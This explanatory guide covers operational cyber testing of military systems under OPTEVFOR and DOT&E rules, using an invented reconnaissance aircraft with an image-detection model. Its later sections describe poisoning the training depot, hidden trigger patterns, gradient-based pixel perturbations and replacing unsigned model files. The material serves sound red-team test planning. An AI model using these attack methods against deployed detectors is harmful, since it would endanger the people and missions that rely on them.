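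The program office, the owner of the test equipment or a responsible engineering authority can declare a component off-limits, and a digitally signed email is enough. OPTEVFOR recognises four main justifications: disruption of real operations, danger to people, irrecoverable effects on the equipment, and damage to the surroundings. A lack of spares does not qualify, and the effort of reloading a one-of-a-kind or obsolete item is not a sufficient reason by itself.

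These rules are sensible but leave a large loophole, because OPTEVFOR concedes that an authority can still make the declaration for other reasons. Only that authority can then lift it. The main safeguard is a Navy rule that requires the program office to find another way to test the component.

OPTEVFOR's red team also avoids destructive attacks, and the agency warns that the effects it observes in a test are often milder than those in its written findings. A team that could wipe the ground station's disks might only prove that it has the necessary access and then disconnect the station for an hour. Readers of the test report have to trust that wiping the disks would cause a longer outage, because the test did not demonstrate it.

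OPTEVFOR settles "go/no-go" criteria during planning, and the plan should be just as clear about when to stop. For the invented aircraft, reasonable stop conditions would be an unexpected loss of the command link in flight, red-team code on a computer outside the agreed boundary, a real emergency that needs the ground station, and signs of a genuine intruder. Someone with the authority to stop the test has to be reachable whenever the team is working.

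### Permission, trusted agents and real defenders

DoD Instruction 8585.01, *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), governs red teams that work across the Department of Defense's networks. Before certifying a team, the National Security Agency evaluates whether the team can imitate an adversary with minimal risk to the networks. US Cyber Command then accredits the team.

Neither step allows the team to enter any particular system. The system's authorising official must give permission for the specific event. An attack on the invented aircraft could cross the ground station's network, the maintenance network and the depot, so the planners may need three signatures. If the depot's official refuses, the team can attack the aircraft but not the depot that supplies its model.

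Under the same instruction, DOT&E oversees the scheduling, planning and reporting of red-team work in tests of designated programs. It also passes the results to Cyber Command, whose defenders may be protecting other systems with the same weaknesses.

The Department of Defense requires every organisation that tests or attacks its networks to report the activity, so that commanders can tell it from a real attack. Defenders who notice the red team should not be able to make that distinction. Red teams also keep the network's owners informed through trusted agents, who sign a non-disclosure agreement before they learn anything about the operation.

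Suppose an analyst reports an unfamiliar login to the ground station. The trusted agent compares the login's time and address with the red team's log. If they match, the agent says nothing, and the testers measure how long the analyst takes to investigate. If they do not match, the intruder may be real, and the test stops.

If the agent normally leads the response to intrusions, the test either loses its best defender or has that defender working with inside information. A better choice is someone who does not stand watch but is senior enough to stop an unnecessary alarm from spreading.

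### Restoring the system afterwards

The program office is responsible for restoration. OPTEVFOR wants the overall test strategy to include time and money for this, and wants early discussions with the officials who certify equipment for release to the fleet. For a ground station, restoration might mean reinstalling the software from a clean copy, deleting the accounts the red team created and changing every password it saw. The red team has to keep a complete record of what it changed, or nobody can be sure the work is finished.

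If program managers forget to budget for this, they will discover the problem late and then have a strong incentive to declare more components off-limits.

### White cards and other substitutes

When testers cannot carry out part of an attack for real, they can use a white card, a simulated event that the test's controllers declare to have happened. The controllers might give the red team a working password, or tell the crew that the video link has failed. Testers can also move an attack to a cyber range, an isolated network built for attack practice, or to a laboratory copy of the weapon. Each substitute provides only part of the evidence that a real attack would.

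Flight safety is the most obvious reason for red teams to attack a grounded aircraft or a rack of its computers instead of an aircraft in the air. Testers can then find out whether the computer accepts the attack, but not how a crew would cope with the failure during a mission. The hypothetical aircraft has no pilot, but it could still hurt people on the ground if it crashed. If its engineers can prove that the computer running the model has no influence over the flight controls, testers may be able to fly it with a replaced model file, since the worst it could do is miss launchers.

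A test attack on a live network might interrupt other people's work. A cyber range avoids this risk but lacks the forgotten accounts and odd connections that accumulate on a live network over the years. OPTEVFOR also considers it very difficult to get authentic human responses in a laboratory or on a range, and warns that a test held only in those settings may not support any conclusion about whether the system is survivable.

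A lack of authority can limit testing as much as safety concerns can. As of October 2025, OPTEVFOR's own red team could test only on site, because it had not yet built and accredited the equipment for remote attacks. The agency has to bring in another certified team for those. If no team is free, the controllers could white-card an outside attacker's entry and start the test from inside the network. The results would then contain no evidence about the network's outer defences.

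The Department's red-team instruction covers its own networks, so a team presumably needs a contractor's consent to attack a computer that the contractor owns. Without consent, testers can examine a copy in a government laboratory or accept the contractor's own test results. But the copy lacks the contractor's staff and working habits, which may be where the weakness is, and the contractor has a stake in the results of its own tests.

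Short test windows lead controllers to grant the team access by white card. They should give it only what a successful attacker would probably have gained. If a phishing email would have captured an ordinary operator's password, giving the team an administrator's password skips a second step that nobody has shown to be possible. OPTEVFOR considers white-carded assumptions when it grades the severity of a weakness, and it can do this properly only if the controllers record exactly what they gave the team.

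Defenders may be unavailable for a test because the centre that monitors the weapon's network also monitors many others and cannot spare people. The controllers then have to decide when someone would have noticed the attack. If they rule that detection takes four hours, and the crew then needs two hours to restore the video, the report will give an outage of six hours. If they had ruled that detection takes one hour, the outage would be three hours. Only the two hours of repair were measured, and a reader who sees a single total will not know that.

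When hardware is missing, testers usually work on a laboratory copy of the system with some simulated parts. OPTEVFOR requires the program office to supply a table comparing the copy's hardware, software and interfaces with those of the fielded system. The agency worries about weaknesses that exist only in the laboratory and weaknesses that exist only in the real system. If the cooperative phase takes place in a laboratory, the red team must spend part of the adversarial phase checking whether the findings hold on the real equipment. OPTEVFOR does not decide whether to accredit the laboratory until testing is complete, so a program can pay for a test and then learn that the agency will not rely on it.

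### The F-35's missing cyber tests

The F-35 program ran into several of these limits at once. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the program's entry in the annual report for fiscal year 2025, testers carried out three of the nine cyber events scheduled for that year. The other six did not take place, mainly because the test team lost a large part of its cyber staff. The program office's funding priorities also reduced opportunities to test. The program planned to hold the remaining events in fiscal year 2026.

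Even in the tests that went ahead, the cyber testers had to narrow their scope because of the aircraft available. The program also needed those aircraft for software development, which a cyber test could disrupt. Flight safety was not the problem, because the aircraft were permanently grounded.

To fix this, the program office set aside AF-3, a retired development aircraft, for cyber testing. The transfer was late, and DOT&E expected the aircraft to be available in the last three months of 2025. AF-3 has the older of the F-35's two electronics configurations. The newer one has different main computers, memory and cockpit displays, so a test that found no vulnerabilities in AF-3 would be weak evidence that the newer computers are secure. By the end of September 2025, 158 of the 812 aircraft delivered to the US services had the newer configuration.

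DOT&E also wants the program to reproduce cyber effects in the F-35 simulator, where pilots rehearse missions. Testers would first find out what an attack does to a grounded aircraft, and the simulator's operators would then impose the same failure on pilots during a simulated mission. This seems to be the best available solution to the flight-safety problem, because it provides some evidence about the crew without endangering anyone. DOT&E had recommended it in its reports for the previous three years.

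DOT&E credits the program with progress in fixing many cyber deficiencies, but the 2025 events revealed more. The program's testers also delivered a report on how the supply chain refurbishes replaceable parts, which is some evidence that testers can look beyond the aircraft. The first phase of the program's mission-based cyber risk assessment started in the summer of 2022 and was only nearing completion about three years later. DOT&E did not publish what the six missing events would have covered, so an outsider cannot tell whether they mattered more than the three that took place.

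### Limits that come with a model

Suppose the depot in the example belongs to the company that developed the aircraft's model. The red team then needs the company's consent to attack the computers where poisoning would take place, whatever data rights the contract gives the government. The company may have good reason to refuse, since it might train other customers' models on the same machines.

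Poisoning also complicates the timetable. Suppose the depot retrains the model in the first week of October on images from September, and the test flights start on 15 October. The red team then has to begin planting images on 1 September. If the plan is due 60 days before the first flight, it has to reach DOT&E by 16 August, about two weeks before the planting starts. Counting the 60 days back from the planting moves the deadline to 3 July. The earlier date is safer because planting the images is part of the attack, and DOT&E should approve the plan before the attack begins.

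A white card can remove the wait. Testers train a corrupted model in a laboratory months ahead, and the controllers load it onto the aircraft on the first morning of the test. The testers can then measure how many launchers the aircraft misses and whether the crew notices, but they don't learn whether the depot's checks would have stopped the poisoned images.

The most serious danger is that the test leaves a corrupted model in service. Reinstalling the approved model file is quick, and its hash confirms that the right file is back. But if the poisoned images are still in the depot, the next monthly model will be trained on them again. The test flights could also corrupt the next model unintentionally. If the depot takes its labels from the operator's confirmed targets, any launcher that the corrupted model misses could go unlabelled in the new training data.

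It is therefore best to poison an isolated copy of the training set and declare the live one off-limits. The program could justify the restriction by citing the danger to real operations. Under OPTEVFOR's rules, it should not cite the effort of retraining the model as its only reason, since this is much like the effort of reloading an unusual component.

The rules of engagement also need provisions for the model. The red team should record the hash of every image it alters. Only the test aircraft should be able to load the corrupted model. The program could arrange this with a separate signing key, but the team would then need another test of whether the normal signature check works. Imagery from the test flights should stay out of the depot. Before anyone flies with the next monthly model, testers should run it on withheld images that include any trigger the red team used.

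### Writing a limitation statement

A limitation statement should let a commander see which claims have supporting evidence. A sentence such as "schedule and access constraints limited the testing of data poisoning" does not do this, because it could describe a program that tested everything except one server or one that tested nothing.

OPTEVFOR gives each limitation a title, a severity, an impact and a mitigation. If testers replace the operational system with a laboratory or a range, the title has to be "Use of cyber M&S", where M&S stands for modelling and simulation. A statement for the invented aircraft, with invented results, might read like this:

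> This limitation falls under "use of cyber M&S," and its severity is major. The company that owns the depot did not let the red team attack its training computers, so the test provides no evidence on whether an intruder could alter the depot's images, whether the depot's staff would notice, or how long they would need to restore a clean training set. As mitigation, testers altered 400 of 20,000 images in a government laboratory's copy of the training set and retrained the model there. The controllers then loaded that model onto one aircraft by white card. The retrained model flagged 31 of 60 launchers, while the approved model flagged 54 of 60 on the same routes. The laboratory used the depot's training code but had neither its image-screening software nor its staff. The program has not scheduled a test at the depot.

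The testers measured the harm but not the attacker's chance of causing it, and the statement keeps the two separate. A commander can learn from it that a model poisoned in this way would find about half the launchers instead of nine in ten, but not how likely such an attack is. The number of altered images also matters, because an enemy who could alter only 40 might do much less damage.

The statement belongs in the plan before the test, without the results. OPTEVFOR requires the test director to ensure that such limitations also appear in the final report. Otherwise a reader might see 31 out of 60 and assume that the red team had broken into the depot.

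"Major" is the right severity here. Under OPTEVFOR's guidance, a limitation may be "minor" if the laboratory is nearly identical to the fielded system and the program has scheduled a later test in the operational environment. It should be at least "major" if the differences are wide and no later test is scheduled. A program manager could try to get a lower grade by scheduling a depot test for next year, but scheduled tests may not happen. The F-35's testers scheduled nine events for 2025 and held three. The statement should therefore include the date of the promised test, and the agency should raise the severity if that date passes without one.

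## Running the cooperative assessment on a system that contains a model

Once DOT&E has approved the plan and its limitations, the testers can begin the cooperative phase. For the invented aircraft, they would probably work in a hangar, with the aircraft parked and the ground station and loader switched on, and everyone would know who the testers were. OPTEVFOR requires full access to the system in this phase, along with help from system experts, whom the program office pays. Its red team goes through reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation and "post-exploitation", or using a captured machine to extract information and reach other networks. Like an ordinary scan, these methods reveal little about the model itself. The depot may also have replaced the model by the time the second phase begins.

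### The standard procedure

DOT&E's 2025 guidebook describes the cooperative assessment in section 4.4.1 and lists the data to collect in Appendix C. Testers record the system's configuration so that readers can tell whether a finding applies to the equipment that units have.

Findings from any of the scans, penetration attempts, access checks and interviews can guide the others. If a scan of the loader reports an outdated file-sharing service, a penetration tester would then try to exploit it, because some reported flaws turn out to be unreachable. An interview might reveal that the whole maintenance crew shares one password, which no scanner would detect.

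OPTEVFOR reports the results as chains of weaknesses, since an attacker usually needs several to harm a mission. It defines a deficiency as a weakness, or a chain of them, that lets an adversary affect the mission from a specific foothold. Suppose the loader still has the vendor's default password, the password gives write access to the model folder, and the aircraft accepts unsigned files. Together these form one deficiency, with physical access to the loader as the foothold. Its severity depends partly on whether the vendor's password is public and how much specialised knowledge the attack requires.

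Defenders take part too, but they record the responses they would make without carrying them out. For example, an analyst might see an unfamiliar login to the ground station. In a real attack, the analyst might disable the account. Disabling it during the assessment would lock the testers out after they had found one weakness, when that access might lead them to ten more. The analyst therefore writes down the alert, the time and the intended response, and the testers continue. They learn which of their actions the defenders could see, but not whether the response would have worked. If the account also runs the video server, for instance, disabling it would have cut the crew's video.

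The guidebook's data requirements also include incidental mission effects. If a routine scan accidentally crashes the video server, the testers should record how long the crew was without video. On the aircraft, they should check whether a scan slows the on-board computer enough for the model to skip frames.

### Extra steps for a model

The Department of Defense's AI manual, 5000.101, contains several requirements that testers can meet during a cooperative assessment, although it does not set out such an assessment for models. The table lists those requirements separately from proposals for applying them to the aircraft.

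| Step | What the manual requires | Proposal for the cooperative phase |
|---|---|---|
| Identify every model and version | Plans consider each model and document changes through versioning | Take the hash of each model file on the aircraft and compare it with the plan |
| Trace weights and data to their sources | The data plan defines the training data's pedigree and history | Trace any pretrained weights to the supplier's release |
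| Check who can alter them | Testers consider the attack surface of the data, model and sensors | Try to change a harmless test file from each type of account |
| Read the model and data cards | The test strategy includes both | Compare the cards with what the testers find |
| Attack the model with full knowledge of it | Live fire testing includes poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | Do this work early, with the trained parameters in hand |

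Vendors use "AI" loosely, which makes it hard to count the models in a system. In its guidebook on developmental tests of AI, the Department of Defense treats programs that follow rules written by people as "just software", for which standard tests are enough. The extra steps are for components that learned their behaviour from data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone system in which a trained detector finds people and vehicles in the video, a conventional algorithm tracks them from frame to frame, and a geometric calculation places them on a map. Only the detector needs the extra steps, but an attack that stops it from detecting objects also leaves the tracker and the map calculation without input.

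A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results under various conditions. A data card explains where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it. Cyber testers can use both to find attack paths. If the data card names a labelling company that appears nowhere on the network diagram, the team has found a group of accounts that nobody has examined. If the model card covers flights above 2,000 metres and the unit plans to fly at 1,500, the effectiveness testers need to know. Developers usually write these cards themselves, so testers need to check them. A card may also be out of date, describing version 7 of the model when the aircraft carries version 9.

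### Why full knowledge makes an attack stronger

With the trained parameters, testers can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence. Suppose a launcher covers 10,000 pixels, the model gives it a confidence of 0.7, and the aircraft flags anything above 0.6. Suppose also that taking any one pixel from black to white would move the confidence by 0.001, up for some pixels and down for others. The testers change every pixel by 2% of the brightness range, each in the direction that lowers the confidence. The total fall is

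10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.2.

The confidence drops to 0.5 and the flag disappears, although a person would barely see the change. Without the parameters, a tester might change each pixel by the same amount in a random direction. Most of the effects would cancel, and the confidence would typically move by about 0.002, a hundredth as much.

Real detectors respond less regularly than this, and an attacker without the parameters has better methods than random changes, such as repeated queries or a substitute model. But the calculation still explains why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness when the testers had only the model's outputs. A successful attack on stored images is also limited evidence, because an enemy cannot adjust individual pixels in the aircraft's camera. The testers should record it as a digital result until somebody has tested a painted pattern by flying over it.

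The cooperative phase suits this work because the developer's engineers are available to explain unexpected results. If an attack fails because the testers prepared the images incorrectly, an engineer may spot the mistake in minutes, while a red team working alone during the second phase could spend a day finding it.

### Getting access to the model and its data

The Department of Defense requires the program manager to make the training data, specifications, trained models and relevant data rights available to the test team as needed to evaluate performance.

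That last condition could cause trouble, because a developer might accept that testers need the model to measure its detection rate but object to their using it to design camouflage. The contract should therefore name attacks on the model as a permitted use and say who may carry them out. OPTEVFOR's red team consists mainly of contractors, so a clause that limits access to government employees could exclude most of the people who would do the work.

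Classification can also keep developers from seeing what testers find. According to OPTEVFOR, classification guides have tended to be vague about possible cyber vulnerabilities and their effects on missions, so its planners ask the responsible authority for a ruling before they write down specific attacks. A pattern that hides launchers from a fielded detector would probably be classified. If the developer's engineers lack the clearance to see it, they will have trouble retraining the model to resist it.

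Seif and colleagues, who include DOT&E's chief learning and artificial intelligence officer, describe three levels of access. In white-box testing, testers know the system's internal workings. In black-box testing, they see only inputs and outputs, and grey-box testing falls between the two. The paper's example of a grey box is a detector already trained on a large collection of photographs, which was public but which the researchers had no time to view in full.

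A right to see the data therefore helps only to the extent that the assessment team has time to examine it. At ten seconds an image, one person could look through 20,000 training images in about 56 hours. A million images would take nearly 2,800 hours, more than a working year.

Sampling helps if the tampering is widespread. If an attacker has altered 400 of the 20,000 images, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attacker altered only 40, the chance falls to about 26%, and the testers would need to sample roughly 1,500 images to get back to 95%. They would also have to recognise the altered image. A wrong label is fairly easy to spot, but a subtle change to the pixels may be invisible.

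### Testing a sealed model

Some contracts may give the government only a sealed model, an encrypted file that accepts images and returns flags. Seif and colleagues report that the evidence that developers generate while building a model is typically proprietary and unavailable to the Defense Department sponsor. The suggestions below are inferences about what testers could still do.

Testers could test everything around the model in the usual way, including whether the aircraft accepts an altered file and who can write to the folder that holds it. They could measure the model's detection rate on their own images, then change the brightness, contrast or angle and measure it again. They could also train a substitute model on the original's outputs, develop attacks against the substitute, and try them on the original.

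Testers can also map the model's mistakes without access to its internals. In the drone example, the researchers made a heatmap of where in the frame the detector missed or misplaced objects, and most of the errors were near the edges. Seif and colleagues suggest that developers could use such summaries to share what they have learned without releasing all their data. Making a heatmap requires only the model's outputs and the correct answers, so testers with labelled images can make their own and compare it with the developer's. If the aircraft's model makes most of its errors near the edges, its operators could fly routes that bring each search area through the middle of the frame.

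Hidden triggers are a much bigger problem, because a sealed model can pass every test that its users have time to run and still contain one. Suppose an attacker trained the model to ignore any launcher marked with a certain grid of black and white squares. A five-by-five grid has about 34 million possible patterns, which testers could try in under four days at 100 images a second. A six-by-six grid has about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years. Both estimates assume the testers already know the trigger's size and position.

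A program could reduce the problem by having testers work on the developer's premises, using the real parameters on the developer's computers and taking away only the results. This is less independent than working in a government laboratory, since the developer could watch how the testers search, but it is still much better than guessing at triggers. If the developer also refuses this, the test plan should state that the team lacked full access to the model, because readers will otherwise assume that a cooperative assessment included it.

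### Keeping some test images from the developer

The AI manual describes four kinds of dataset. Developers train the model on the training set and use the validation set to adjust the training. Developers and testers share an ordinary test set so that they evaluate the model consistently. Only the fourth, the independent test set, is off-limits to developers. It contains some images like those in training and some that differ, to test how the model performs in new conditions.

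The manual is slightly inconsistent about which test data to withhold. Under its section on data management, test organisations are to withhold "the test datasets", but under an earlier section they share ordinary test sets with the developer. DOT&E presumably meant the independent set. A contract should specify that set by its full name, or the developer could reasonably ask for all the images.

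In the cooperative assessment, the independent set provides a baseline, so testers can run the model on it before and after an attack and attribute the difference to the attack. Seif and colleagues point out that the Defense Department may have sensitive images it cannot share with companies. These are natural candidates for the set, but if the model misses a launcher that appears only in secret photographs, the likely cause is a gap in its training rather than an attack.

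Giving the developer feedback on individual images can make the withheld set less useful for later tests. Suppose the model finds the launcher in 2,700 of 3,000 withheld images, or 90%, and the testers give the developer the 300 it missed so that the next model can learn from them. Those 300 images are then no longer withheld, but if the testers remove them from the set, the same model would score 100% on the rest without having improved. It is better to choose a random part of the set in advance for feedback and never disclose individual results from the rest. The set will need new images over time, and the manual provides for adding them.

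The program manager must work with the test organisations to appoint a trusted agent, who helps develop and maintain the test datasets. The trusted agents who know about a red-team operation have the same title but a different job. The cooperative team should include the dataset agent's computer in its access checks, because the computer may hold the withheld images.

### Retraining between the two phases

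A gap between the phases gives the program time to fix what the testers found. If testers find in March that the aircraft accepts unsigned model files, engineers can add a signature check before the red team attacks the system in May. OPTEVFOR prefers to hold both phases on the same test asset, which saves money and shortens the second phase.

Suppose the cooperative phase ends on 20 March, the adversarial assessment begins on 12 May, and the depot retrains the aircraft's model in the first week of each month. Even if the aircraft is the same, the red team will face a model two versions newer than the one the testers examined. The AI manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train models, including during test events, and to identify the checks each retraining calls for. It leaves the choice of checks to the planners.

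The simplest approach is to freeze the model until both phases are over. Changes to the model then can't explain any difference in the results, and the red team can rely on the earlier findings. But if the testers discover a pattern that hides launchers, the fix is probably to retrain the model, which can't be done during the freeze. The results also go out of date quickly. A test report published in August would describe a March model that units stopped using in April, unless the program had frozen the model for the whole fleet and gone without five months of improvements.

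Another option is to let retraining continue and repeat a fixed set of checks on each new model. The Department of Defense already tells testers to automate as much functional, regression, performance and security testing as possible, so repeating the checks each month could take little effort. The testers should compare the models image by image, a form of what the manual calls differential testing. Suppose the March model finds 900 of 1,000 launchers and the April model finds 905. The April model may have missed 40 launchers that the March model found, while finding 45 others. If 30 of those 40 are the same type of launcher, somebody should look at that type's training images before the aircraft flies.

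Fixed checks can miss new ways to evade a retrained model. A camouflage pattern that testers designed against the March model may fail against April's even if April's has just as many weak points, because retraining has shifted them. The monthly checks should therefore include a search for new patterns as well as tests of the stored ones. Testers who have the trained parameters can automate the search, but it will be slower and less reliable for a sealed model.

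The third approach is to test the update process itself. On an isolated copy of the depot's system, the testers could submit a batch of mislabelled images and see whether the depot's screening catches it. They could then submit an inferior model for approval and check whether anyone can release it without a second signature. The results apply to every later model that goes through the same process, so this approach is the most worthwhile of the three for a model that changes monthly. The test does not show whether any particular model is good, because a well-protected process can still produce a bad model from data that nobody has tampered with.

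A combination seems best for the aircraft. The testers would examine the update process during the cooperative phase, run the fixed checks and a new search for patterns after each retraining, and freeze the model only for the adversarial assessment. If a monthly check shows a large change, they would repeat the full-knowledge attacks before the red team starts. The plan should define "large" in advance, for example as a fall of ten percentage points in the detection rate for any important type of launcher.

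OPTEVFOR gives similar advice for "agile" systems, which change often. It suggests a full cyber test of the first fielded configuration, then smaller tests scoped to changes in the system and the threat. But its example of a configuration change is an upgrade from Windows 10 to Windows 11, which any planner would notice. It also suggests that planners consider not testing an application on its own if it opens no new attack paths and runs in an environment that testers have already assessed. This advice has the same gap as OPTEVFOR's three questions about retesting, because a program that receives a new model file every month could follow the advice and never test another model.

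### Mistakes that make the results misleading

| Mistake | How it shows in the record |
|---|---|
| The report presents a clean scan as proof of a secure model | The evidence about the model consists of software versions, settings and patches |
| The testers examined a different model from the one in use | The hashes from the two phases differ, or nobody recorded them |
| The testers barely attacked the model | The report says that no attack succeeded but gives no hours, number of queries or level of access |
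| The developer has seen the withheld images | The model scores far better on them than on newly collected images |
| Nobody asked the defenders what they saw | The defenders' log is blank, without even an entry saying that they saw nothing |

A clean scan is the easiest of these to misread. DOT&E (2014) gave the cooperative phase the ambitious aim of identifying all significant vulnerabilities and the risk that an adversary would exploit them. A reader who knows this may take a short list of findings to mean that few vulnerabilities remain. That inference is risky for ordinary software and much riskier for a model, because the Department of Defense considers traditional comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components and warns against generalising from particular tests. The report should state separately what the testers learned about the computer and about the model. If they only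 scanned the computer, the entry for the model should read "not tested".

Retesting a repair can also mislead testers. OPTEVFOR's procedure for verifying corrections calls for the cause of each deficiency, the action the program took and the method of retesting. If the aircraft had accepted an unsigned model file, the retest is straightforward, because testers can try to load several unsigned files and check whether it rejects them all. If a camouflage pattern had hidden the launcher from the model, the developer may have added pictures of that exact pattern to the training data. The new model will then recognise the pattern and pass the retest, but a slightly different pattern may still hide the launcher. Testers should design new patterns against the repaired model before they close the finding.

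## Running the adversarial assessment and measuring mission effects

The red team starts the second phase with scripts that OPTEVFOR calls attacker storyboards. Each one describes how an insider, nearsider or outsider could attack using weaknesses found in the cooperative phase. The test plan states the effect the attack should have on the mission, but the red team chooses its techniques during the test, so it can switch to another route if the program has fixed the weakness it expected to use.

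DOT&E describes this phase in section 4.4.2 of its 2025 guidebook and lists the data to collect in Appendix D. Testers record the attack vector (how the team got in), whether the system's protection held, when the defenders detected the attack, how they responded, how the unit recovered, and the effect on the mission.

### One attack, from first access to restoration

Suppose the invented aircraft's engineers did not finish the signature check in time, so the aircraft still accepts unsigned model files when the assessment begins on 12 May. The crew flies two four-hour missions a day, at 07:00 and 15:00. Engineers have shown that the model cannot affect the flight controls, so the testers may fly with a replaced file. An invented log of the attack might look like this:

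| Time | Event | Data it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 09:00 | The red team plugs a laptop into a maintenance port in the hangar | Attack vector |
| 13 May, 14:30 | The team logs in to the loader with a maintainer's password and replaces the model file | Protection |
| 14 May, 06:00 | The crew loads the file, then flies both of the day's missions with it | Mission effect |
| 15 May, 07:00 | The crew flies a third mission with it | Mission effect |
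| 15 May, 11:30 | An analyst notices the login in the loader's records | Detection |
| 15 May, 13:00 | The crew disconnects the loader and cancels the afternoon mission | Response |
| 15 May, 20:00 | Maintainers reinstall the approved file, and its hash matches | Recovery |
| 16 May, 06:00 | The aircraft passes a check on stored images and returns to service | Recovery |

The defenders took 45 hours to notice the login, and the crew acted an hour and a half later. The file did no harm until the crew loaded it, 15 and a half hours after the login, so an analyst who had noticed the login that evening could have prevented the whole effect. Testers should record when the harm began as well as when the red team got in, because the defenders had the time between the two to prevent it.

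Recovery also has two possible end points. The approved file was restored seven hours after the crew responded, but the aircraft returned to service ten hours after that. An engineer would probably report the first time and a commander would care about the second, so the record should include both.

### Fields for an attack on a model

Some of the guidebook's fields suit network attacks. They include an address, a port (a numbered channel through which a program accepts connections) and a privilege level (what the attacker's account is allowed to do). A tester can fill in all three for the replaced file but none for a pattern painted on a launcher.

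| Data | Replaced model file | Painted pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The loader's address on the maintenance network | None |
| Port | The loader's file-sharing service | None |
| Privilege level | A maintainer's account that can write to the model folder | None |
| Detection | When the analyst noticed the login | When the operator noticed an unflagged launcher, if anyone did |
| Response | Disconnecting the loader | Watching the unflagged footage more closely |
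| Recovery | Reinstalling the approved file | Retraining the model on pictures of the pattern |
| Mission effect | Launchers missed | Launchers missed |

A form with three fields left blank would correctly record the painted-launcher attack, but nobody could repeat the attack from it. Even for the replaced file, the network fields show only how the file arrived, not how it affected the model's behaviour.

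A few more fields would fix this. They are proposals, not DOT&E requirements. For each attempt, including the failures, testers could record:

- the model's version and hash
- the input, meaning the saved frames along with the distance, angle and light
- the model's confidence score and the threshold for a flag
- the correct answer for each frame
- what the attackers knew about the model
- what the operator did with the output

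The aircraft either flags an object or doesn't, so the confidence score is useful for showing how close a failed attack came to working. Suppose the aircraft flags anything above 0.6 and gives an unpainted launcher a score of 0.83. One pattern lowers the score to 0.81 and another lowers it to 0.62. Both attacks fail, so they would look the same in a record that has only the flags. But the second pattern would work with only a slight improvement, or on a slightly hazier day.

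Getting the scores may require extra recording equipment or software. The Department of Defense lists "cognitive instrumentation" among its methods for developmental tests of autonomous systems, which presumably means recording a system's internal perception and decision-making. If the program builds such recording into every aircraft, the operational testers can use it at little cost. If engineers add it only for the test, the testers have to check that it does not slow the on-board computer, since that could make the test aircraft perform differently from the ones that units fly.

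Developmental testers may get more detailed advice. A July 2025 briefing (CSIAC, 2025) listed an online appendix, planned for that August, on cyber developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. An operational test agency could borrow fields from the appendix but would still have to write them into its own plan.

### From an exploit to a mission effect

To show how an exploit such as a replaced file affects the mission, testers need a measure of what the mission is meant to achieve. This is easier in the Navy because OPTEVFOR requires the questions in a cyber test to mirror those in the effectiveness test. If the effectiveness testers ask whether a unit can find launchers in its assigned area, the cyber testers can ask whether a unit under attack can do the same, and use the same measure.

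The kind of effect also matters. *Introduction to Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* (Wells and Hoover, 2016), a set of slides from the Department of Homeland Security's test office, distinguishes three kinds. Denial blocks a mission task, degradation makes it slower or worse, and manipulation alters the information that decision makers receive. The replaced model degrades the search and arguably manipulates information too, since the commander sees a map with too few launchers on it. For degradation and manipulation, the slides suggest measuring the probability that someone detects the attack. They omit this measure for denial, presumably because a crew would almost certainly notice that a mission had stopped.

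Direct measurement gives the strongest evidence of an effect. The unit flies the mission with the replaced model, and the testers count the launchers it reports. If that is too dangerous or expensive, operators in a ground station on a range or in a simulator can work with recorded imagery that the replaced model has processed. This evidence is weaker because the operators know that no real flight depends on them, and the recordings may not match the mission's conditions. The weakest evidence is an expert's estimate of what would have happened.

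Testers often have to rely on the weaker methods. OPTEVFOR notes that the red team may run storyboards for only some of the attack chains in its findings, so testers must determine the effects of the others another way. The final report should state the method used for each effect. Otherwise a commander may give an engineer's guess the same weight as a result measured in ten flights.

The order of strength ranks measurements by realism, but a realistic measurement can still be imprecise. A thousand stored images give a good estimate of how often a model misses launchers, but three flights are too few. For the aircraft, it makes sense to measure the model's loss on stored images and the operators' performance in a ground station, then use flights to check whether the combined prediction is about right.

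### Working the chain for the aircraft

Suppose the attack cuts the share of launchers the model flags from 0.90 to 0.60. The operator confirms every correct flag and also finds one in three of the launchers that the model missed. The share that the model and operator find together is then

0.90 + 0.10 × ⅓ ≈ 0.93 without the attack, and

0.60 + 0.40 × ⅓ ≈ 0.73 with it.

The model loses 30 percentage points, but the mission loses only 20 because the operator makes up a third of the model's loss. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says more generally that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance.

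The number most likely to be wrong is the one in three missed launchers that the operator is assumed to notice. If operators tell testers they would notice half, the prediction under attack rises from 0.73 to 0.80. The rate may also change during an attack. Launchers that the approved model misses are probably hard to see, in shadow or under nets, so a person will miss many of them too. A replaced model can miss launchers in the open, which are easier for an operator to find. If the operator finds half of the launchers that only the attack hides, and still a third of the rest, the team finds 78% and the mission loses 15 percentage points. But operators who have learned to trust the model's flags might find fewer, because they may have stopped looking at the rest of the picture.

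The definition of a successful mission can change the result even more. Suppose each search area contains two launchers and the model's and operator's misses are independent. If the unit has to report both launchers, the success rate falls from 87% to 54% (0.93² and 0.73², calculated before rounding), a 33-point loss that exceeds the model's own. If reporting one is enough, the rate falls from nearly 100% to 93%. A program manager could truthfully describe the same attack as reducing mission success by 7 points or 33, so testers should define success in the plan before anyone sees the results.

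The log also includes a cancelled mission, which the red team did not cause directly. With the replaced model, the unit found an average of 0.4 fewer launchers per mission, or 1.2 fewer over the three missions. It would normally have found about 1.9 launchers on the cancelled mission, so by this count the response did more damage than the attack. The crew may still have been right to cancel, because nobody yet knew what the intruder had changed. But with a clean copy of the model and a quick way to check the aircraft, they might have flown that afternoon.

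### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

In the log, the analyst found the intrusion from a login. The crew had very little to notice when the model missed launchers. Over three missions, the aircraft passes over six launchers. For each one, the chance that the replaced model misses it and the operator finds it is 0.40 × ⅓, or about 13%. The operator therefore has a 42% chance of catching none of the model's mistakes in all three missions, compared with 82% for the approved model. Catching at least one mistake is some evidence that the model has changed, but it also happens 18% of the time with the approved model.

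A model's strange mistake does not imply an attacker, because the small input changes that alter its output are sometimes undetectable, according to slides from CSIAC. A model that detected a launcher yesterday may miss it today because the sun is at a different angle.

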